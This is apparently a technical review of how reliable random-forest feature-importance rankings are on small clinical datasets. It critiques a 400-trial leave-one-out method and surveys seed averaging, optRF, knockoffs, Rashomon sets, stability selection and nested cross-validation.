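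In a summary table, the paper rates the stability of its own method as high, tenfold and leave-one-out cross-validation as moderate, and the 80/20 split and leave-one-subject-out validation as unstable. But leave-one-out and leave-one-subject-out validation are the same procedure on the Alzheimer's data, so the difference in their ratings suggests that the ratings are partly noise.

### Where 99.5% could come from

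Vos and colleagues report the following accuracy scores for two datasets:

| Validation | Breast cancer | Alzheimer's disease |
|---|---|---|
| 80/20 split | 100% | – |
| Tenfold cross-validation | 97% | – |
| Leave-one-out | 97% | 100% |
| 400-trial method | 99.5% | 100% |

The paper describes these levels as similar, although its abstract claims higher predictive accuracy. A higher score would not in itself be an advantage, because validation measures how good a model is and does not improve it. The single 80/20 split had the highest score, but the best validation method is the one whose score is closest to the model's performance on new patients.

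The 99.5% is also hard to explain. If the method's accuracy were the share of correct predictions over all trials, it would be the average of 400 leave-one-out scores and should be close to 97%. (The accuracy table gives 630 patients and the list of datasets 683, which makes little difference here.)

With 683 patients, 97% accuracy means about 20 errors and 99.5% means about three. Suppose that leave-one-out validation produces 3.4 errors on average over all seeds. If the errors are roughly independent, the standard deviation between seeds is at most $\sqrt{3.4} \approx 1.8$. A run with 20 errors would then be about nine standard deviations above the average, which is too far to be explained by an unlucky seed.

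Vos and colleagues do not explain how they combine one person's 400 predictions into a single result. The table shows the credit a patient would receive under three possible rules, depending on how often individual forests classify that patient correctly.

| Chance that one forest is right | Share of trials | Majority vote | Right at least once in 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 33% |
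| 1% | 1% | 0% | 98% |
| 40% | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

A majority vote could raise the accuracy from 97% to 99.5% only if at least 34 patients were borderline cases that most forests classified correctly. A rule that counts a patient as correct after a single success would raise it much more easily. That rule would also fit step 4, which keeps only the successful trials, and the researchers' remark that the chosen features "contributed most to achieving 100% accuracy". But under such a rule, accuracy would rise with the number of trials, regardless of the model's quality. Different forest settings or a different set of patients could also have caused the gap. The researchers' R code is public, so others can check which rule it uses. Until the rule is clear, 99.5% is not comparable with 97%. The reported running times also seem too short for 400 forests per person on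 the larger datasets.

For the Alzheimer's data, a single leave-one-subject-out run classified all 48 people correctly, so further trials could not improve the score. A perfect score on 48 people is compatible with a true accuracy of about 93%, even if the predictions are treated as independent. The task is also easy. In the 2015 analysis by Besga and colleagues, a random forest using only clinical observations classified 60 of 63 people correctly, while one using only blood markers classified 38 correctly. The clinical observations included FAST, which tracks the decline that accompanies dementia in stages, from no difficulties to being unable to hold up one's head. A model that relies on FAST therefore has information close to the diagnosis itself.

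### The check against earlier findings

Vos and colleagues also used the Alzheimer's data to test whether their method finds the right features. They took their list of features known to matter from the 2015 analysis, in which Besga and colleagues had compared patients and controls on each variable with Welch's *t*-test. This test checks whether two groups have different averages without assuming that they vary equally. Five variables had $p < 0.001$: FAST, apathy, executive function, attention and memory.

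Four of these five, all except executive function, were in the top five of the 400-trial ranking. Tenfold cross-validation had three of them in its top five. The 80/20 split also ranked FAST first, but its top five included two variables that were not among the eight strongest in the *t*-tests. Vos and colleagues conclude that their method is better at identifying clinically relevant features.

The match is much better than chance. Five features drawn at random from 23 would include at least four of the five significant ones only about 0.3% of the time. But the advantage over tenfold cross-validation is only one feature on one dataset. All three approaches ranked FAST first, as did the decision trees that Besga and colleagues used ten years earlier.

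A bigger problem is that the "earlier findings" come from the same project. The dataset's public page, *Alzheimer's Disease versus Bipolar Disorder versus Health Control MRI data* (2020), lists the 2015 article among the publications that used the data. The two analyses had different numbers of patients and controls, but they probably included many of the same people. If the patients recruited in Vitoria were unusually apathetic, apathy would stand out in both the *t*-tests and the forests, and their agreement would look like confirmation. A better test would compare the ranking with results from another hospital.

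A second check by Vos and colleagues has this problem to an even greater degree. They calculated the Spearman (rank-order) correlation between each of the 23 variables and the diagnosis in the same 48 people, and found a pattern consistent with their ranking. Their discussion describes this as a high Spearman correlation between "expected and predicted feature importance", but they report no such figure, and the correlations they calculated do not compare two rankings.

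It is also unclear why a good forest ranking should match a list of *t*-tests. A *t*-test assesses one variable at a time, whereas a forest can combine variables and may make little use of one that repeats information from another. It is therefore not necessarily a mistake that executive function is missing from the top five. If the goal were to match the *t*-tests, their own results would be enough, and those don't depend on a random seed.

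### Keeping features only when the answer was right

Step 4 discards the features of every forest that misclassifies the person left out. A reasonable argument for this is that those features may have caused the error, so they are of little use to a doctor who wants to know what identifies the disease.

But a forest can predict correctly without using informative features. In the Alzheimer's data, a forest that classified everyone as healthy would be right for all 34 controls, and the method would keep its features each time. Keeping only the forests that predict correctly can also reverse a ranking. Suppose 280 of a patient's 400 forests rank anxiety first and 120 rank memory first. If 20% of the anxiety forests and 60% of the memory forests are right, the method keeps 56 anxiety forests and 72 memory forests. It then reports memory as this patient's most important feature, although 70%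 of the forests ranked anxiety first and most of the 400 predictions were wrong.

The effect is strongest for the patients who are hardest to classify. If only ten forests classify a patient correctly, that patient's ranking is based on ten trials, and if none do, the patient has no ranking. Doctors would probably most want an explanation for these patients. The filter changes almost nothing for easy patients, so the problem would hardly show in the Alzheimer's data, where even a single run classified everyone correctly.

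The filter in step 4 also limits where the method can be used because it requires the correct diagnosis, which researchers have for study patients but doctors don't yet have for new ones. The method could rank features for a new patient only after someone had diagnosed the patient by other means.

A simple alternative is to record the features from all 400 forests and report separately how often the forests were right. A reader could then see which features the model relied on and how far to trust it for that patient.

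### Rankings that leave out the person they describe

The ranking in step 5 uses a forest's built-in importance, which is calculated only from the people in its training set. That set excludes the subject here, although Vos and colleagues call the ranking subject-specific.

Suppose a clerk corrects an error in person 7's memory score. The 400 forests for person 7 stay the same, and so does person 7's ranking, unless the new score changes which predictions are right. The forests for the other 47 people change, because they are all trained on person 7's data. The correction can therefore affect the other people's "subject-specific" rankings more than person 7's own.

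The training sets for any two people in the Alzheimer's data share 46 of their 47 members, so their rankings should be nearly identical. Vos and colleagues found that every individual ranking matched the group ranking. The design makes this agreement likely on any small dataset with a few dominant variables, though they present it as a feature of this dataset.

On the supposed diabetes data, the ranking for subject 1 differed from the group ranking, which Vos and colleagues consider important. But the forests for subject 1 and subject 2 share 349 of their 350 training records. The difference could come from the one record left out, the filter, chance in the 400 trials, or the second round of voting that produces the group ranking. None of these has much to do with how the forest classified subject 1. At most, the comparison measures the record's influence on the model by showing how much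 the ranking changes when that record is missing from the training data.

SHAP comes closer to what the researchers wanted because it explains individual predictions. They did not use it, partly because its results changed with the seed, but their repeated trials are designed to solve that problem. Averaging each person's SHAP values over many seeds would reduce the seed noise and still describe the individual, though it would take more computation.

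Vos and colleagues also write that their method accounts for changes in feature importance over time, because it records importance in each of many trials. The trials run one after another, but they all use the same measurements of the same people, taken at recruitment in the Alzheimer's data. Repeating the training therefore cannot show whether memory becomes more or less informative as the disease progresses. Finding that out would require measuring the patients again.

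### 447 seeds for 19,200 forests

Because the seed is the sum of the person's number and the trial number, different people share most of their seeds. For example, person 1's tenth trial, person 2's ninth and person 3's eighth all use seed 11. With 48 people and 400 trials each, the sums run from 2 to 448, so the 19,200 forests use only 447 distinct seeds. Every person's trials include the same 353 seeds, and persons 1 and 2 share 399 of their 400.

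Vos and colleagues added a reply to this concern in the published version, arguing that leave-one-subject-out validation "naturally" mitigates any bias from neighbouring seeds. Each forest trains only on other people's data, and the seed affects only the random choices inside training, so no information about the test subject can reach the model. They also say that 400 trials cover a wide range of random states, and that a hash function, which scrambles its input into a seemingly unrelated number, could replace the sum.

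The first part of the reply is correct, because shared seeds do not leak test data into training, but it answers a different objection. The problem is that shared seeds make the forests less independent. When two people's training sets differ by one member and their forests start from the same random numbers, the forests may make some of the same random choices, so their errors cancel out less when the method combines them. The group ranking therefore rests on less evidence than 19,200 independent forests would provide.

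In practice, this is the least serious of the three problems. Each person's 400 seeds are different, so the individual rankings are unaffected. Neighbouring seeds such as 42 and 43 are not a concern either, because R scrambles a seed before using it. Even for the group, several hundred distinct seeds average out most of the seed noise. The hash function that Vos and colleagues suggest would remove nearly all the overlap in seeds, and the formula $400(i-1)+t$ would give every forest its own seed. Neither would reduce the overlap between training sets, which comes from having only 48 people.

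### Similar methods

No one appears to have independently replicated the full method. Its central idea, combining importance scores from many seeds, is older and does not need the filter or the individual rankings. *Advantages of Synthetic Noise and Machine Learning for Analyzing Radioecological Data Sets* recommends running an algorithm many times and comparing each variable's importance with that of artificial noise variables. In an example with 1,000 runs, where a score of 1 is the noise level, one variable averages 2.0 and ranges from 1.2 to 3.5. Another averages 0.5 but reaches 1.1 in some runs, so a researcher who ran the algorithm only once could mistake it for a useful predictor. The 400-trial method has no such baseline, and it always produces a top five, even if no feature is better than noise.

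*Exploring an Intermediate Colorectal Cancer Screening Test Based on Stool Proteomics*, a more recent study, used a similar approach to look for stool proteins that could help doctors decide which patients need a colonoscopy. The researchers set aside 28 of their 141 samples for testing. On the other 113, they ran each of five algorithms 50 times with different seeds and recorded the 25 most important of 334 proteins in each run. They combined the lists with a Borda count, which gives a protein more points the higher it ranks in each list and adds up the points.

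This procedure avoids several problems with the 400-trial method. The Borda count is an explicit rule that uses each protein's position, the ranking is meant to describe the group rather than explain individual patients, and the 28 test samples are not used to choose the proteins. However, the procedure still averages over seeds on the same 113 samples, so a protein that stands out in those samples by chance can stay near the top in all 50 runs.

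## Whether repetition makes feature rankings trustworthy

A feature ranking can be reliable in three senses. It may stay the same when researchers retrain the model with a new seed, stay the same when they study new patients, or put the most informative variables at the top. One property does not guarantee another. For example, an alphabetical list of variables never changes, but it contains no information about the disease. The 400-trial method of Vos and colleagues changes only the training seed, so it directly improves only agreement between seeds.

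*Asymptotic Theory and Phase Transitions for Variable Importance in Quantile Regression Forests* (2025) divides a random forest's error into three parts: the randomness of growing trees, chance variation in the training data, and a systematic bias. Adding trees removes only the first. *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures* (2026) similarly distinguishes "procedural variability" from the variability that comes from drawing a new dataset.

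### Measuring agreement between rankings

Suppose two forests with different training seeds rank six variables from the Alzheimer's data like this (the ranks are invented):

| Variable | Rank, seed 1 | Rank, seed 2 | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAST | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Memory | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Apathy | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Attention | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Executive function | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Anxiety | 6 | 5 | 1 |

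The Jaccard index compares only the top of the rankings. It is the number of features that two lists share, divided by the number that appear in either. The two top-three lists share FAST and apathy and contain four different variables in all, so the index is 2/4 = 0.5. Spearman's rank correlation uses every position. The squared differences add up to 8, which gives

$$1-\frac{6\times 8}{6\,(6^2-1)} = 0.77.$$

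Some overlap occurs by chance, and the amount depends on how many of the available variables each list includes. Two random sets of five variables out of 23 have an average Jaccard index of 0.13, while two random sets of four out of seven average 0.42. In the long COVID analysis in *A systems microbiology framework for reproducible multi-dataset omics integration*, an algorithm kept about four of seven genes in each of 50 cross-validation runs, with an average index of 0.61. Most of the agreement beyond chance came from two genes that it chose in every run and a third that it chose in 80% of runs. It chose each of the other four in 42% of runs or fewer.

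Feature rankings can correlate strongly even when their top features differ. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared models that use 47 features to predict how goods travel. Their rankings had correlations between 0.83 and 0.98, because most features had little importance in every model. But their top fives had an average Jaccard index of only 0.44, which means about three shared features. A researcher who wants a short list of biomarkers should therefore check how much the short lists overlap.

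### Four hundred forests are one large forest

A random forest's built-in importance is an average over its trees. If tree $t$ of forest $s$ gives a feature the score $h_{st}$, averaging $S$ forests of $T$ trees each gives

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_{st}\right)=\frac{1}{ST}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_{st}.$$

The right-hand side is the importance from a single forest of $ST$ trees. Trees in a random forest grow independently of one another, so it makes no difference whether they started from one seed or from 400. Averaging 400 forests of 500 trees on the same patients is the same procedure as growing one forest of 200,000 trees. (Some software rescales each forest's scores, for example so that they add up to 1, and the two results then match only approximately.)

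Let $m(D)$ be the score that an infinitely large forest would give the feature on dataset $D$, and let $\tau^2$ be the average variance between trees on one dataset. The variance of the averaged score is

$$\operatorname{Var}\big(m(D)\big)+\frac{\tau^2}{ST}.$$

This has the same form as the formula for repeated splits. More seeds shrink the second term, and the score converges on $m(D)$. If a blood marker happens to be unusually high in these 14 Alzheimer's patients, that accident is part of $m(D)$, and adding seeds does not remove it.

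The equivalence does not extend to gradient boosting. Each tree there corrects the errors of the trees before it, so adding trees changes the model and can't replace averaging over seeds.

### Voting on ranks

Vos and colleagues vote on each forest's top features instead of averaging the scores, so their ranking can differ from that of the 200,000-tree forest. A vote records only whether a feature reached the list, not by how much. Suppose a feature needs a score of 0.051 to reach the top five. Marker A averages 0.050 with a standard deviation of 0.001 between seeds, and marker B averages 0.049 with a standard deviation of 0.004. If the scores follow a bell curve, A reaches the top five in 16% of forests and B in 31%. Voting therefore ranks B above A despite B's lower average, because B's scores vary more. Running more seeds makes both rankings more certain but doesn't remove the difference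 between them.

With voting, one extreme run has little influence, and researchers can combine algorithms whose scores have different units, as the stool-protein study did with its Borda count.

### How stability grows with the number of trees

In *optRF*, Lange, Gültas and colleagues (2025) measured the random seed's effect on 45 public breeding datasets, 44 on crops and one on chickens. Each had more genetic markers than individuals. For a given number of trees, they ran ten random forests on the same data and calculated the intraclass correlation of the importance scores, which is the share of variation that comes from consistent differences between markers rather than differences between runs. A value of 1 means that all ten runs agree. They also counted the top 5% of markers in each run as selected and measured how well the selections agreed using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level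 agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Data | Trees | Stability of scores | Agreement on the top 5% | Selected markers found in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 45 datasets | 500 | 0.376 | 0.253 | – |
| Average of 45 datasets | recommended number | 0.956 | 0.860 | – |
| Maize yield, 1,134 markers | 500 | 0.612 | 0.492 | 14% |
| Maize yield, 1,134 markers | 17,000 | 0.983 | 0.918 | 73.7% |
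| Chicken egg weight, 139,101 markers | 500 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0% |
| Chicken egg weight, 139,101 markers | 137,000 | 0.845 | 0.482 | 19.3% |

The default of 500 trees was too few for choosing markers in these datasets. Predictions were much more stable than feature rankings, with an average stability of 0.955 at 500 trees, so a forest with stable predictions may still have an unstable ranking.

These results fit the averaging argument quite well. If seed noise is inversely proportional to the number of trees $T$, the intraclass correlation should be $1/(1+c/T)$, with $c$ constant for each dataset. The maize result at 500 trees gives $c \approx 317$, and so a predicted correlation of 0.982 at 17,000 trees. Lange and colleagues measured 0.983. For the chickens, the same calculation gives 0.83, and they measured 0.845. By this rule, 400 default forests would reach about 0.998 on the maize data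 and 0.88 on the chicken data.

The formula also shows why stability rises more slowly as trees are added. Raising stability from 0.5 to 0.9 takes nine times as many trees, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 takes eleven times as many as that. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of trees. The optRF software fits a slightly more flexible version of this curve to forests of 250 to 2,000 trees, then recommends the number of trees at which adding ten more would raise stability by no more than one millionth.

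A selection of top-ranked items takes longer to stabilise than the scores used to rank them. *Optimising random forest for prediction based decision-making processes*, the optRF guide, uses the example of selecting the five most productive wheat plants out of 50. With 250,000 trees, the predicted yields had a stability of 0.998, but the selection of plants had a stability of only 0.909.

A clinical dataset with 23 variables should need far fewer trees than one with thousands of markers, but having fewer people increases the number needed. For two wheat datasets with the same trait and the same number of markers, optRF recommended 9,000 trees for 759 plants and 75,000 for 61 plants. Lange and colleagues did not test whether the selected markers affect the traits, and a stability of 1 would not show that they do.

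### Identical scores from different genes

Short lists of genes, called signatures, are attractive for diagnosis because they are cheap to measure. In *Assessing Random Forest self-reproducibility for optimal short biomarker signature discovery*, Debit, Poulet and colleagues (2025) fixed the signature and the split, trained 25 forests, and checked whether all 25 had exactly the same AUC. Although the title might suggest otherwise, this does not test whether a forest finds the same signature twice.

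One study compared 15 versions of random forest on breast, lung and thyroid cancer. For each cancer, 48 to 91 patients had each given a tumour sample and a healthy one. The researchers narrowed more than 9,000 genes to between 9 and 38, then drew random gene signatures from these and tested each signature on 50 random half-and-half splits.

On the lung data, 13 of the 15 versions had an average AUC of 1. Tumour tissue is so easy to recognise that quite different forests can all score perfectly. Debit and colleagues extracted the decision rules and found that the genes, thresholds and number of steps could differ between forests. Equal AUCs are therefore poor evidence that the forests rely on the same genes. The main stability scores are also somewhat inflated, because their formula leaves out any split or signature with no stable result.

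On a harder task, detecting breast cancer from microRNAs in the blood of 282 women, AUC averaged between 0.70 and 0.80. The researchers accepted a coefficient of variation of up to 0.4%, which is a standard deviation of about 0.003. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives a much larger standard deviation, about 0.04, for testing on half of those women, so the seed was a minor problem for the AUC. The best version scored 0.81 out of 1 for stability, but ten of the twelve versions shown scored below 0.35. The study does not show how often a new seed would produce a new signature.

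### Variables with many distinct values

A decision tree uses the threshold that best separates patients from controls. A blood marker with a different value for each person has many possible thresholds, and one of them may separate the two groups well by chance, whereas a yes-or-no variable has only one possible threshold.

A dataset of three patients and three controls might include two variables that have nothing to do with the disease. One is a yes-or-no variable that divides the six people three and three. The other has six different values and so five possible thresholds. Over all 20 ways of assigning the diagnoses, the yes-or-no variable reduces Gini impurity by 0.10 on average, while the best threshold on the other variable reduces it by 0.215. A decision tree will therefore usually split on the second variable, and impurity importance will rank it higher.

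Carolin Strobl and colleagues described this bias in 2007. Averaging over seeds makes the importance estimates more precise but does not remove the bias. Permutation importance is less affected because it tests each tree on people whose data were not used to choose its thresholds. In the Alzheimer's data, the bias should favour blood markers over FAST, which has only a few stages, so it probably does not explain why FAST ranked first.

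### Two nearly identical blood markers

Suppose markers A and B measure almost the same protein, and marker C measures something less informative. With only A and C in the data, A has an importance of 0.16 and C has 0.10. When B is added, some trees use A and others use B, so the two split the importance. The numbers below are invented and, for simplicity, A and B still total 0.16.

| Analysis | A | B | C | Order |
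|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without marker B | 0.160 | – | 0.100 | A, C |
| One seed | 0.088 | 0.072 | 0.101 | C, A, B |
| Another seed | 0.075 | 0.085 | 0.098 | C, B, A |
| Average of 400 seeds | 0.082 | 0.078 | 0.100 | C, A, B |
| Average of 400 seeds, new patients | 0.077 | 0.083 | 0.100 | C, B, A |

Averaging over many trials stops A and B from swapping ranks. If the gap between them has a standard deviation of 0.010 from one seed to the next, its average over 400 seeds has a standard deviation of 0.0005, so the gap of 0.004 is eight standard deviations. Every rerun of the 400 trials would put A ahead of B. But a few different patients at another hospital could reverse the order, and the reversed order would be just as consistent across reruns. C would also rank first at both hospitals, even though the protein behind A and B is more informative.

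How the credit divides depends on the forest's settings. Each split considers only a few variables, so at least one of the two copies is available more often than a single marker would be, and their combined importance may exceed 0.16. Permutation importance can also understate A's value, because shuffling A reduces accuracy only slightly when other trees in the forest can still use B.

In *MCIR* (2026), adding two redundant features to simulated household energy data reversed about a third of the pairwise orderings among the original features, both for a tree-based version of SHAP and for permutation importance. Adding 32 reversed about two-thirds.

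Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when equally good models rank two features in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining, and complete, with no ties. They checked the proof by computer. If the ranking follows each model, it changes when retraining produces the other one. Keeping the same order would contradict one of the models, and tying the two features would make the ranking incomplete.

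How unevenly a model credits A and B depends on its type. The imbalance is most extreme in LASSO, which in Caraker and colleagues' analysis gives one marker all the credit and the other none. In gradient boosting, whichever marker the first tree picks leaves less for the other to explain. They calculate that boosting can overweight that marker by a factor of $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two, which comes to 8.6 at a correlation of 0.94. In a random forest, the imbalance shrinks as trees are added. They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models trained with different random seeds and reporting indistinguishable features as tied. That supports the use of repeated trials, but a top-five list doesn't allow ties, so it would give A or B a rank that the data may not justify.

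### Drawing new samples of patients

Stability selection varies the patients instead of the random seed. Researchers draw many random subsamples, usually of half the patients, run a selection algorithm on each, and keep the features that it chooses in more than a set share $\pi$ of the subsamples. If a marker's selection depends on a few unusual patients, the algorithm will often not choose it in subsamples that exclude them.

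Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann showed in 2010 that, under certain assumptions, the expected number of false selections is at most

$$\frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,p},$$

where $p$ is the number of features and $q$ the average number chosen per subsample. With $q = 5$ and $\pi = 0.8$, the limit is 0.04 for 1,000 features. For the 23 variables in the Alzheimer's data it is 1.8, which is little comfort for a list of about five.

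Correlated markers are again a weakness, as *Unveiling patterns* points out in a review of selection methods. If markers A and B both measure the same protein, and the algorithm picks A in half of the subsamples and B in the other half, neither reaches the 80% cutoff and the protein disappears from the results.

The subsamples also overlap, so recurrence among them is weaker evidence than recurrence among separate groups of patients. In *Urinary extracellular vesicle microRNA profiles and prostate cancer biopsy outcome*, a five-fold analysis selected 27 measurements all five times, but any two training groups shared about three-quarters of their patients. The importance of those 27 still varied on held-out patients. The researchers treat recurrence as a reason to develop a measurement further, not as proof of biological relevance.

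A guarantee that holds for each split can fail when the splits are combined by vote. *Select-then-Knock* (2026) proves this with a counterexample for the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected features that are false. Suppose, as a simple case, that every split selects nine real markers and one false one, a rate of 10%. If the false marker is always the same but the real ones differ from split to split, a vote keeps only the false one.

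### Comparing a marker with a fake copy

A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a feature that has about the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the outcome. *Gradient boosting with knockoff filters* describes knockoffs as negative controls. A real feature has to beat its copy to be selected.

Wallace, Mentch and colleagues (2023), in *Use and misuse of random forest variable importance metrics in medicine*, studied stroke using data on 4,512 people, 124 of whom had a stroke within five years. The data included 157 features per person. Out-of-bag permutation importance from a random forest ranked two measures of lung function highest, followed by age and height. The two lung measures had a correlation of 0.94. Wallace and colleagues explain that this method can assign importance to a variable merely because it is correlated with a real risk factor and the forest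 happened to use it.

The knockoff version compares a forest trained on the real data with one trained after a feature, or a group of features, is replaced by knockoffs. Importance is the resulting loss of sensitivity or specificity on people outside the training set. Neither lung measure stood out. Medications and measured medical risk factors contributed most to sensitivity, and age and diastolic blood pressure were among the largest contributors to specificity.

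Replacing one feature measures what it adds to all the others. Replacing only marker A would barely reduce the model's performance, because marker B remains. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend replacing related features together. Replacing A and B as a group would measure the protein's full contribution.

Their new ranking is more medically plausible, but as they acknowledge, that does not make it correct. The ranking also rests on very few patients. The reported losses of sensitivity match whole numbers of the 124 strokes: seven for medications, five for measured risk factors and four for diastolic blood pressure. The model missed one more stroke when all 15 sleep-laboratory measurements were replaced, but three more when only the three measurements of sleep continuity were replaced, which is hard to explain except by noise. Repeating the comparison with new seeds and new knockoffs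 would remove some of this noise, but it would still use the same 124 strokes.

Few clinical researchers use such methods. Wallace and colleagues looked at 23 recent papers that reported random-forest importance and found only one that used a measure they considered rigorous.

### Looking at every good model

A forest is one of many models that may fit a small dataset equally well. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) draw bootstrap samples of the data and, for each sample, find the *Rashomon set*, which contains every model of a given type whose error is within a chosen margin of the best. They then calculate each feature's importance in every model, which gives a distribution for each feature instead of a single score.

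Resampling matters here because the set of good models is unstable. For one simulated dataset of 124 cases, its size ranged from ten models to more than ten thousand across 500 bootstrap samples. In one sample, a variable's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across the good models, so some of them did not rely on it. In another sample, the same variable's importance ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, so every good model relied on it.

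Finding every good model is possible only for simple model types, such as small decision trees and linear models. More bootstrap samples have the same limit as more seeds. Donnelly and colleagues used 738 bootstrap samples in a study of HIV, enough to estimate a probability to within 0.05 of the value that unlimited samples would give, with 95% confidence. But their 74,031 cells came from only two donors, so resampling the cells could not show how the genes' importance varies between people.

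### Tests where the true features are known

In simulated data, researchers know which features produce the outcome, so they can measure both stability and correctness. In four simulations with six to ten variables each, Donnelly and colleagues' method separated all the real features from the irrelevant ones, but so did ordinary random-forest importance when they took its median over 500 bootstrap samples. The methods differed in how well they estimated each feature's importance. Donnelly and colleagues' intervals contained the importance measured on new datasets 95% of the time, while each of the other methods they tested failed almost completely for at least one variable. Across 50 new datasets from each simulation with noise, their intervals also overlapped more than those of two other methods based on Rashomon sets.

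*RoSHAP* (2026) includes a harder test, with only a few real features among 1,000. Ten bootstrap runs ranked eight of the real features in the top 12, and 1,000 runs ranked no more of them there. The extra runs mainly improved the rank of the weakest real feature, from 317th to 85th. It still ranked far below many useless features, perhaps because the dataset contained too little information about it.

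A 2026 comparison, *Benchmarking Sparse Variable Selection Methods for Genomic Data Analyses*, counted how often each method chose real and irrelevant features in 100 simulated datasets. When features were correlated and at least a tenth of them were real, a random forest always chose the real features and never the irrelevant ones. But when 30% of the features were real, a Bayesian spike-and-slab model chose real features 21% of the time and irrelevant ones 33% of the time. A researcher who trusted the features it chose most often would have favoured the wrong ones.

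## Errors that repetition does not remove

Averaging over many splits or seeds reduces noise that varies between runs. If the same error affects every run, more repeats narrow the spread of the results but do not correct the error. Three such errors are common in studies of small clinical datasets: reporting the best of many results, counting records as if they were patients, and assuming that a model will work equally well in another population.

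### Picking the best result

Suppose single splits of a dataset give an average AUC of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.045, about what An and colleagues measured for meningioma. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 splits will on average lie 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, at 0.91.

| Splits tried | Expected best AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.91 |
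| 1,000 | 0.95 |

If a researcher reports only the best split, the score is too high because the researcher chose that split after seeing the result. The researcher can still truthfully write that the model was not trained on the test patients.

Williams and Schuler (2026), in *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation*, describe the same temptation in a drug trial. A statistician plans in advance to use machine learning to adjust the estimated effect for differences between patients. The drug shows no effect. The estimate depends on the seed, which can control both how the models are trained and how the patients are divided. Knowing this, the statistician tries again with a different seed. This time the effect is significant, and the second result goes into the submission instead of the first. Williams and Schuler call this a form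 of p-hacking, which means changing an analysis until it gives a significant result.

Estimates can vary so much between random seeds that trying several and keeping the best result can mislead. In a simulated dataset of 100 people, Williams and Schuler estimated a treatment effect with random forests under 1,000 seeds. When the people were divided into two parts, about 90% of pairs of seeds gave estimates more than one percentage point apart. Even if seeds account for only a tenth of an estimate's variance, an analysis of a drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing a significant benefit with one seed, and about an 8% chance if the best of 20 seeds is kept.

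Fixing one seed in advance prevents researchers from searching for a favorable one, but the result still depends on an arbitrary draw. Averaging over several seeds fixed in advance solves both problems.

### Choosing among pipelines

Averaging gives much less protection when researchers choose among pipelines. A pipeline is a complete recipe for a model, including how to prepare the data, which features to use, which algorithm to train and with what settings. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, give a short proof that the winner's score is too high on average. If $m_i$ is the measured score of pipeline $i$, then

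$$E[\max_i m_i] \ge \max_i E[m_i].$$

The left side is the average score of the apparent winner, and the right side is the average score of the pipeline that is really best.

Suppose eight pipelines all have a true AUC of 0.70, and sampling variance gives each measured score a standard deviation of 0.05. If the scores were independent, the highest would average 0.77. Scores from the same patients are usually correlated, and with a correlation of 0.8 the highest would average 0.73. Repeating the splits does not lower either figure, because the researcher still picks the pipeline that happens to suit these patients best. Tsamardinos and colleagues cite an earlier study of real datasets in which this overestimate was often 5–10% of the AUC for samples smaller than 100.

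Choosing features before cross-validation has the same effect. Suppose the Alzheimer's study had also measured 1,000 blood markers that have nothing to do with the disease. The marker that best separated the 14 patients from the 34 controls would have an AUC of about 0.82. A model built on it would score well however often researchers redrew the folds, because they had used data from the people in every test fold to choose the marker.

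Such choices could produce a pattern seen in published results. *A refined approach for evaluating small datasets via binary classification using machine learning* (Steinert, Ruf and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of autism studies in which smaller datasets went with higher reported accuracy, although the better training data in larger datasets should raise accuracy. Selective publication of good results could also explain it.

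### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation, here the kind used for tuning, removes this bias by repeating the whole choice without the test patients. Krstajic, Buturovic and colleagues (2014), in *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, set out a repeated version. With ten parts, it works like this:

1. Divide the patients into ten parts with similar proportions of each outcome, and set one part aside.
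2. Cross-validate every candidate pipeline within the other nine parts, several times with new divisions, and choose the one with the best average score.
3. Train the chosen pipeline on all nine parts and test it on the part set aside.
4. Do the same for each of the other parts, and combine the results into one score.
5. Repeat everything with new divisions and average the scores.

Any step that uses the diagnoses, including feature selection, must use only the nine parts of the data set aside for training. Different training sets may lead to different choices, so the score measures the procedure for choosing a model rather than one particular model. To get a model for use, researchers repeat the procedure on the data from all the patients.

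Krstajic and colleagues tested the procedure on chemical datasets, some as small as clinical ones. Repetition helped with choosing model settings. On 322 compounds, 50 single runs of cross-validation produced six different settings for one type of regression, so a researcher who ran it once would have chosen a setting partly by luck.

The final error rate also varied, from about 13% to 23%, over 50 nested runs predicting which of 79 compounds cross from the blood into the brain. This range reflects only how the same 79 compounds were divided, not sampling variance, so it does not support the paper's conclusion that the model's error on a large sample could be anywhere in that range. An error rate of 18% on 79 independent compounds has a standard error of about four percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 10–26%.

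Tsamardinos and colleagues propose a correction that takes less computation because it requires no further training. It reuses the predictions that ordinary cross-validation has already made for every patient with every pipeline. They draw patients with replacement, pick the pipeline that does best on the patients drawn, and score it on the patients not drawn. The corrected score is the average over a few hundred draws. In their tests, this method removed about as much of the bias as nested cross-validation did.

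### Testing the whole search against chance

An unbiased score can still be good by luck, especially with few patients. Steinert and colleagues therefore recommend combining repeated nested cross-validation with a permutation test. Researchers shuffle the diagnoses among the people, which breaks any link between the data and the disease, and rerun the analysis. After $B$ shuffles, of which $b$ score at least as high as the real analysis, the p-value is

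$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+B}.$$

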